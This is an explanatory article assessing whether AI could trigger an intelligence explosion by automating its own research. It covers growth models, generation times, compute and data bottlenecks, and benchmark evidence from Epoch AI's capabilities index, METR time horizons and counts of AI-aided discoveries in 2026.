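
When r is above 1, the equation predicts infinite efficiency on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the table's first case, infinitely many more doublings would fit into the three months after the 17th. With Chan and colleagues' values, efficiency becomes infinite about two months after progress reaches the tenfold pace. They take this as a sign that the model breaks down, not as a forecast.

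Equations of this kind have failed before. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. The curve described a long period of accelerating growth fairly well, but it included nothing that could stop the growth.

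Ord concludes that the standard equation makes it look too easy for a real feedback loop to reach a singularity. One reason is that the equation makes the speed of progress proportional to a power of A, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date. If the speed is instead proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity.

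The larger problem is that the standard equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately sped up research. In practice, somebody has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one, and the time this takes is called the generation time.

Ord illustrates its importance with an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, computers do the research on faster computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 2 years, the next takes 1, then ½ and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

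Now suppose that each round always takes two years, perhaps because building a chip factory takes that long however clever the designers are. After four years there have been two rounds, and computers are four times as fast. Larger gains per round wouldn't make growth infinite either, because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. A measure of ability that started at 2 and squared itself every six months would have 78 digits after four years, but it would still be finite.

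A singularity therefore needs generation times that shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, continuing in that pattern, meet this condition because they add up to two years. Times of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, continuing in that pattern, do not, because their sum grows without limit. If the condition holds, the gains do not need to grow, since adding the same fixed amount in every round is enough to reach infinity in a finite time.

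Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself in seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. Improving the training of new models takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips takes decades. AI could greatly shorten many of these times, but each would still have a minimum.

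If no round of Solomonoff's loop can take less than three months, the first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round takes 3 months. After four years computers are 32 times as fast, whereas without the minimum they would be infinitely fast. From then on, their speed increases 16-fold every year. Ord finds a similar sequence plausible for AI, in which progress accelerates while AI shortens the generation time, then continues at a very high but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off at some limit.

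Li and colleagues reach a similar result by changing the standard equation so that each advance helps research only after a fixed deployment delay. Any such delay, however short, removes the singularity, but growth can still be very fast. With the r that Chan and colleagues use and a delay of three months, the total number of doublings so far itself doubles about every six months in the long run.

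Ord's correction therefore weakens the case for a singularity much more than the case for a fast takeoff. An intelligence explosion only has to compress years of progress into months, and a loop with a fixed generation time can do that if each round brings a large enough gain. As Ord points out, research that ran ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year, with many of the same dangers, even if its growth curve had an ordinary shape.

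The correction also affects how to read the evidence. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is faster than exponential, but it could continue in the same pattern forever without a singularity. A shrinking doubling time is also inconclusive, because it may come from larger gains per round rather than shorter rounds. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

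### More researchers or better ones

The standard model describes gains in efficiency, not intelligence. Its variable A is the number of AI workers the chips can run, and nothing in the equation makes those workers more intelligent. Ord says the model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", and that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done. Ho and Whitfill make the same point by noting that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably make little difference to the world.

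Chan and colleagues also try to account for intelligence. They suppose that better training methods produce more capable systems instead of more numerous ones, and that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to those gains. This leaves the equation unchanged, but they admit that the assumption is questionable. If one brilliant researcher can achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, gains in intelligence are worth more than the model allows, and r is too low. But intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, and measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

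Whether intelligence is growing faster than exponentially may depend on the scale used to measure it, and there is no agreed scale that could settle the question. Ord uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the usual rating scale, but the same progress is exponential when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Tadepalli offers a partial solution by separating two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but the tasks that still need people slow the research down. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks.

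Tadepalli estimates capability returns from the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The estimate is 3.45, far above the 1.07 for efficiency, though its range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values below 1. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. The model still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, so it does not model growing intelligence.

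The equation also handles a sudden increase in the number of researchers poorly. Full automation might raise a company's research workforce from thousands to millions. A thousandfold increase would immediately make progress 63 times faster with a λ of 0.6, and about 16,000 times faster with a λ of 1.40. Chan and colleagues avoid this jump by starting their calculation at today's pace. This makes their example cautious in one respect, but it leaves the transition to full automation out of the model. Ho and Whitfill object that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the model for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a sudden increase of this size.

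The simple equation also leaves out possible shortages of compute and data, and research tasks that AI can't do. The two METR researchers who co-wrote the economists' paper are least certain about a more basic link in the loop, which is how much an increase in AI's capabilities speeds up the search for better algorithms. They call their own estimates a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

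## Checking what could slow the loop

Shortages of compute, data or human help, and training runs that take months, would all limit the loop's speed, but most wouldn't stop it. In the example by Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress has to rise tenfold. A limit at twice today's pace would prevent that, while a limit at fifty times today's pace would make little difference.

### Compute for experiments

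Researchers usually have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. A company that automates its research might suddenly have millions of AIs doing research, but they would have to share the chips that a few thousand people used before. Careful thought can replace some experiments, since better researchers discard weak ideas sooner and learn more from small tests. People disagree about how many experiments it can replace.

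Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. A standard formula for research effort, F, is:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight, and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort rises 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula takes a simpler form, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

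A σ below 1 therefore caps research effort at a level that depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of a tenth and σ is still 0.5, the cap is ten times the original effort. That would rule out endless acceleration but not a large one-off speed-up.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a first estimate of σ at leading AI companies. Whitfill also worked on the estimates of r. The paper uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, to examine how the companies responded to prices. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds by sharply increasing its compute per employee, that suggests it can use compute in place of researchers.

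The baseline calculation gives a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour are good substitutes. The alternative calculation replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, because useful tests may have to grow as models grow. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

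Both calculations fit the history, in which companies gave each researcher far more computing power. In the baseline, they did so because compute was cheap; in the alternative, because useful experiments had become bigger. If the alternative is right, software alone could produce an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced. In that case, human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

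The data are poor. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The alternative calculation therefore holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they warn that its result could be badly wrong. The baseline's σ falls to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate compute prices differently, while the alternative's σ stays near or below zero in every check. They also point out that if the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. This somewhat favours the alternative, but 27 observations and a guessed input aren't enough to decide between them.

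Whether a limited supply of chips would slow the loop depends on whether the compute needed for an informative experiment grows in proportion to the largest training runs. If researchers can learn what they need from tests a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand times as many. But if the fraction stays at a thousandth, a fixed stock of chips still allows only a fixed number of experiments, which any new researchers would have to share. The limit eases only if the fraction keeps shrinking because AI gets better at predicting large results from small tests. More efficient algorithms don't ease it by themselves, since they reduce the compute needed for tests and full-sized runs by the same factor. A company could check this in its own records by finding the smallest test that would have identified each past improvement and seeing whether that size rose over the years.

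People disagree about whether the public record shows that small experiments can uncover large algorithmic advances. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats the question as a key crux. The LessWrong discussion of the piece includes the finding that the largest advances couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions. One reply there counters that three of the largest, including the transformer, first appeared in experiments equivalent to about an hour on one modern chip, some ten million times smaller than a frontier training run. According to the reply, a method need not work as well in a small test as in a large one, as long as the small test shows that it will work later. That distinction is fair, but the transformer's early results are easy to pick out in hindsight, and the reply concedes that there is little evidence on how predictable such successes were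 beforehand.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scale, which small tests could easily miss. By contrast, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other fields suggest, and that there is a good chance compute won't slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages.

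### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose that AI does 90% of research work ten times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. A project that took 100 days now takes 19, with 9 for the automated part and 10 for the rest, so it runs 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 days would limit the speed-up to ten times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
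|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the 19-day project, people do a tenth of the original work, but their part takes more than half of the time. Even infinitely fast AI would therefore less than double the project's speed. Automating more of the human tasks would raise that limit.

Those who expect a fast takeoff reply that the human share will keep shrinking. If it falls from 10% to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 100 times. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which automating both software and hardware research can in principle cause an explosion, even with some tasks resisting automation, if automation advances fast enough. They also admit that there are no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard or how much they would slow research. A company can also shrink the human share by dropping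 some human checks, which would speed up research but make it somewhat less safe.

The arithmetic depends on AI doing its own share faster, which a company with many AI workers won't necessarily achieve. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem before long. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam likewise doubts that large swarms of agents bring dramatic gains.

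The growth equation already allows for some of this through a λ below 1. Another reply is that one fast researcher doesn't have the coordination problems of ten ordinary ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the economics blogger Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), writes that today's AI systems already work at about ten times human speed. But a fast researcher still has to wait for experiments.

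### Long training runs and scarce data

Training a large model can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year, no matter how capable the researchers were. This would be the kind of minimum generation time that Ord describes.

Chan and colleagues mention two workarounds, though they say it is unclear how far either can go. A company can keep improving the same model after its main training run, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability with less training. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of doing this later training well is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things. For more efficient methods, Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that found ways to cut a language model's training time by 1%. That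 would save less than a day of a three-month run, though AlphaEvolve dates from 2025 and later systems are much more capable.

More efficient training would be a stronger workaround for long training runs once progress had already sped up. On the same chips, a one-week run uses about a thirteenth of the computing power of a three-month run, so software would have to become 13 times as efficient to compensate. That would take about 17 months if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume for today, or about seven weeks at ten times that pace. A company moving that fast would gain by replacing long runs with short ones, so the length of training runs would mainly slow the early part of an explosion. These estimates are optimistic, because the methods that help most at large scale would help less in the shorter runs.

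A shortage of data could also slow the loop. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that surpass them. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly got around this by letting models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This approach should also suit AI research, because agents can test changes to training methods on a computer. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow and expensive laboratory work.

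In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers the claim that AI can't automate producing better data. In a study that used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, Patel and others compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate it artificially. This is ordinary machine-learning work, which AI could take over without expert knowledge of any other field.

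The study covers public datasets for pre-training, so it provides little evidence about the later stage, in which companies pay experts to design tasks for models to practise on. It shows that a shortage of text need not stop progress in pre-training, which is a large part of training, but not that the same methods would give a model the knowledge that chemists get from experiments.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* uses an analogy to address data from the physical world. The human ability to learn evolved for hunting on the savanna, but people can also use it for string theory. Similarly, an AI that invented a way of learning from few examples inside a data centre could probably use it outside, and it would have some real tasks to check it on. The analogy is suggestive, but human learning was tested in the physical world over a very long period of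 evolution, and a data centre lacks that kind of feedback. Forethought does expect data to slow an explosion.

### Whether AI can measure progress in research

Lambert accepts that AI will automate a lot of engineering and basic model research, but he has doubts about what comes after. Agents are already good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. But a model that scores better isn't always more useful to people, and it may be no better at designing experiments. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together across many measures at once. He recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about software that would automatically find better model designs, but that the software never changed his job.

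He calls the result "lossy self-improvement", in which AI becomes central to its own development, but friction uses up more of the gains as companies add agents and compute. He also expects managers to keep deciding who gets expensive computing time, though he thinks this will slow progress only slightly. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, and doubts that faster work on known methods will produce the new paradigms that AI still needs.

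Patel was replying to a similar objection, from Cindy Wu on social media, that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that AI can't cheat. He argues that good measures exist, such as error on unseen text, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. The first measure doesn't answer Lambert, who already grants that AI can reduce prediction error. Patel answers him better by pointing out that advances in learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and both proved useful almost everywhere.

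Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also challenges the claim that AI lacks the originality for research. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, even though there is little evidence that it can ask profound new questions. Patel thinks that ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, and persistent searching can find those. He adds that researchers had most of the ideas behind the transformer about two years before anyone combined them. If he is right, what Lambert calls a new paradigm may often be a combination of known parts.

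Attempts can be much harder to check in AI research than in formal mathematics. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and learn from each one. An attempt in AI research may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it worked. How closely AI research resembles mathematics therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is also the unresolved question about compute.

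### Whether the loop is strong enough

A sceptic can accept that none of these brakes is absolute and still expect no takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. As a rough illustration, suppose a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a further 1 or 2%, and each later gain is likewise a tenth or a fifth of the one before. The total improvement is then about 11 to 12.5%, and most of it still comes from outside the loop.

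Smith summarises the reasons for Naam's estimate. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in ability adds less speed than the one before, faster progress takes exponentially more compute and money, and there was no sign of acceleration yet. Naam still expects progress to be incredibly rapid compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

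Later evidence has weakened the last of these reasons the most. Naam published in late September 2026, before METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. Patel cites that estimate as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. The argument about cost has held up better. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more than the one before. If so, a software loop may need a growing supply of chips to keep going, and would then depend on the slower hardware loops.

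Naam's factor of five to ten also describes a loop in which people still do much of the work, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Under Amdahl's law, going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speed of research tenfold. This doesn't refute Naam, because the speed of research is different from the strength of the loop, but it means a weak loop today is limited evidence about a fully automated one. Chan and colleagues think productivity gains from newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold for an explosion.

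In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether the loop would last long enough. To produce years of progress in months with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real data, it would have to keep running while efficiency improved by many orders of magnitude, and it could start well but fizzle out before then. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident in such a long run, and puts its chance over the next three years at perhaps 10 to 20%. A strong start would not by itself refute this view, because the early rounds are weak evidence of where the limits lie.

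Kokotajlo, who took the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%. He expects fully automated research to speed up progress dramatically, after which current weaknesses, such as AI's need for large amounts of data to learn, would "melt away relatively quickly". His argument works only if the acceleration can begin while AI still has those weaknesses. If the need for data holds the loop back, researchers would have to reduce it before that acceleration could start.

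## Measuring whether capabilities are growing faster

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what will happen once AI does nearly all of the research, which nobody can observe yet. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, capabilities should be growing faster than they used to, and outsiders can look for that in public data. They have to choose a scale, fit a trend to the best models of each period, decide where the trend might have changed, and compare the slopes before and after that point. A bad choice at any step can make growth seem to accelerate when it hasn't, or hide a real acceleration.

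### Choosing a scale

Suppose the longest task that AI can complete takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months, to two hours, then four, eight and sixteen. This is steady exponential growth. A chart in hours curves steeply upwards because each gain is twice the size of the last, but a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, shows a straight line. For a quantity like this, acceleration means that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

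A scale with a ceiling causes the opposite error. Once scores on a test have risen from 50% to 90%, only ten percentage points remain, so progress will seem to slow however good later models are.

Some scales will show an acceleration even if models improve at a constant rate. METR bases its time horizons on a fixed 50% success rate, whereas *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with the people who tried the same tasks. If people also fail more often on long tasks, a model could eventually match them at every length, and its horizon would then be infinite. The curve has to rise steeply before that point. This scale may help show when AI catches up with people, but it can't show whether progress is accelerating.

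As Ord's chess example suggests, no scale is uniquely correct. A practical approach is to use a scale on which past progress was roughly a straight line, and to choose it before the new results come in. If the line later bends, progress has at least departed from its past trend.

### Testing for a break in the trend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Its default analysis includes only models that beat every earlier release.

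Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the process.

Progress since 2023 had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then growth two to three times as fast. But several other curves predicted about as well, so the data were consistent with either a single speed-up or a continuing one. The difference matters a lot for judging a takeoff claim, because a strong feedback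 loop should keep raising the growth rate, whereas a new training method can raise it once.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training for that setup. However, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have tried hardest to improve, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

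Epoch AI also checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster than it was. It drew straight lines between releases and used a value for every day, and its main conclusions held.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gives a model an ECI score when it has results from at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks. The difficulty is putting easy and hard tests on one scale. The mathematics index in the April report shows how this can work. It uses the formula

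P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ−b)))

where P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Fitting the formula to all the results at once makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, provided other models link the tests together.

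The ECI sets its arbitrary scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. A gain of 14 points therefore doesn't mean that a model is 14% better at anything.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the slope at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A straight line fits the 13 record-setting reasoning models well. Extending that line to 12 November 2026 gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record.

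Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new score is about six points above the line, or five months ahead of it, and is at the very top of the interval. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November noted that the score beat the earlier trend, and within days Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Two companies reaching that level makes a fluke less likely, but Epoch AI has not published a newer slope than September's 14 points a year.

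Part of the gap may come from revisions to the scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, three points below the later figure. If the same revision raised all the top scores by three points, it would account for half of Fable 5.2's lead over the September line.

Another part may come from spending more on each answer. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, on a different index, the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as much text as the median model. A higher score at a higher cost is still a real gain in ability, but it may come from a bigger budget rather than better research. A fairer test of research progress would compare models at the same cost per task.

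Short periods are also misleading. From 9 June to mid-August, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5, while the trend line rose by 2.5 points. But from June to November, the record rose by 11.5 points, a rate of nearly 28 a year. An observer could have announced a stall in August and a doubled rate of progress in November.

The next few record models should help distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth. The September line reaches about 175 by mid-May 2027. If the November scores were a one-off jump and the old slope continues, the record should be near 181 by then. If the slope has doubled, it should be near 188.

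### Time horizons

METR pays skilled people to do a set of software and research tasks, and measures each task's length as an average of the times of those who succeed. It gives AI models the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of four hours means that the model would succeed about half the time at tasks like METR's that take people four hours. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for four hours, or that it can do any four-hour job.

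The result can depend on very few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. It had failed every task lasting two to four hours, a range with only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company that trained its next model on such contests could greatly raise the horizon without improving much else.

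METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a January 2026 update that shortened this to about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. A seven-month doubling multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year, and a four-month doubling by 8. The shorter doubling time is an acceleration even on a logarithmic scale, and it matches the faster growth in the ECI.

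The faster growth could still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of it to companies rapidly increasing reinforcement learning from a low base, which they can't do for long once it takes up a large share of their computing power. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years and then returned to the old pace, they would still be about ten times longer than under the old trend.

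The result also depends on the choice of a 50% success rate. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%. The 50% figure was slightly above trend, while the 80% figure was on trend or slightly below. The two used to rise together, so a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suspects that noise has inflated recent 50% figures.

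The larger problem is that METR is running out of hard enough tasks. When it updated the set in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that relatively few tasks were beyond the latest models. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, METR can no longer tell from the data at what task length the model's success rate would fall to half. In spring 2026, METR's early result for Claude Mythos Preview was a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom, which amounts to almost 11 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The measurement is therefore too imprecise to confirm or rule out a jump equal to a few months of progress.

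Todd expected Mythos to have a horizon of around 40 hours, judging from its other scores, but the longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for the role it has come to play. That seems right for the newest models, but it is a weaker argument against the earlier speed-up, which also appears in measures that don't use METR's tasks.

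### The Mythos jump

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. The company measures its models on its own version of the ECI (AECI), which includes internal benchmarks. Up to Opus 4.6, its best models had gained 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error.

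Being five months ahead describes where a model stands. Measuring how fast progress is going also requires choosing when the faster period began. Anthropic tried more than one date. If the break comes at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it comes at Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but the new slope then covers only two months. Anyone who chooses the date after seeing the jump can choose the result they want, so it is better to tie the break to an outside event, such as the first reasoning model, or to name it in advance.

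Todd considers four explanations. First, Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a period behind its rivals. Second, Mythos might come from an unusually large training run. Using it cost about five times as much as using earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. Third, AI might be acquiring general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that let it handle ever longer tasks. Fourth, AI might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the first two most plausible.

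Opus 4.7, Anthropic's smaller model, stayed close to the earlier trend line, which fits the explanation that Mythos departed from it because it is a larger model. This result is weaker evidence against a feedback loop, because work on Opus 4.7 must have been nearly finished before Mythos could help.

The jump also looks smaller on Epoch AI's public index. Outside estimates that convert Anthropic's figures to that index put Mythos Preview roughly on trend. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that Anthropic released to the public in June, scored 162.5 when the trend line was at 162.0. Even if Mythos Preview was already that good in April, it would have been three points above the line at the time, or about two and a half months ahead of trend instead of five.

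The two indexes probably differ because they weigh skills differently. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and more tasks in which the model works as an agent, while mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch AI's. Claude models tend to score above their overall level in software and below it in mathematics, according to a data insight on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page. Lee found the reverse for GPT-6 Astra, which led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software by 164 to 167. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely because coding matters more for the software loop, but Anthropic chooses the tests used to measure its own models. METR relied on the same index for the benchmark trend in its estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, as the website Globaia notes.

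Tuning to benchmarks is another possible cause. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares it to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance test. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. But a gap between scores and useful work creates a false acceleration only if it keeps growing. For example, one of the studies in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that passes a popular test. If that share stays at half, scores overstate ability by a similar amount every year and the slope is still informative.

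Mythos alone is poor evidence of a faster trend. The November scores are better evidence because they came from two companies and because an outside group compared them with a trend line it had already published.

### Whether discoveries have sped up

Counting new discoveries is another way to avoid the problems of benchmarks. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) collects public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

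The clearest change is in security flaws. The table covers the file-transfer tool cURL, the encryption library OpenSSL, the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | In 2026 so far | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
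| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported a spike in disclosures after Mythos. But these counts depend on effort as well as ability, and people may be spending far more on searching, with or without AI. Disclosures of serious flaws have also generally risen less than those of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, all disclosures rose by 45%, while the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by only 10%. However, attacks can come months or years after a disclosure.

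In mathematics, METR found some acceleration but had trouble measuring it. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month on the main preprint server almost doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. Lists of open problems are a better guide because people wrote them before the current models existed. Thirteen problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 were solved between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first part of 2026, AI helped solve one more and half of another, and three mathematicians solved a third problem. METR judged the famous lists by David Hilbert and the Clay Mathematics Institute too sparse to show a trend.

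The autumn's results make the case in mathematics much stronger. In October, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is on Hilbert's list of problems, the Clay Institute's, and one Stephen Smale drew up in 1998. The same month, the researcher Sophie Huiberts described an AI solution to another of Smale's problems, an efficient method for linear programming whose number of steps doesn't depend on the size of the numbers involved. Together with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which METR had already counted, these results mean that three of Smale's eighteen problems were resolved in 2026, compared with four in the preceding 27 years.

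The exact rate is still hard to determine because a company that publishes 722 manuscripts in one day may have produced them over months. The count also depends partly on how many problems the model was given, and Mowshowitz reports that it had tried about 4,000. But mathematics has clearly accelerated, by more than METR could show in August.

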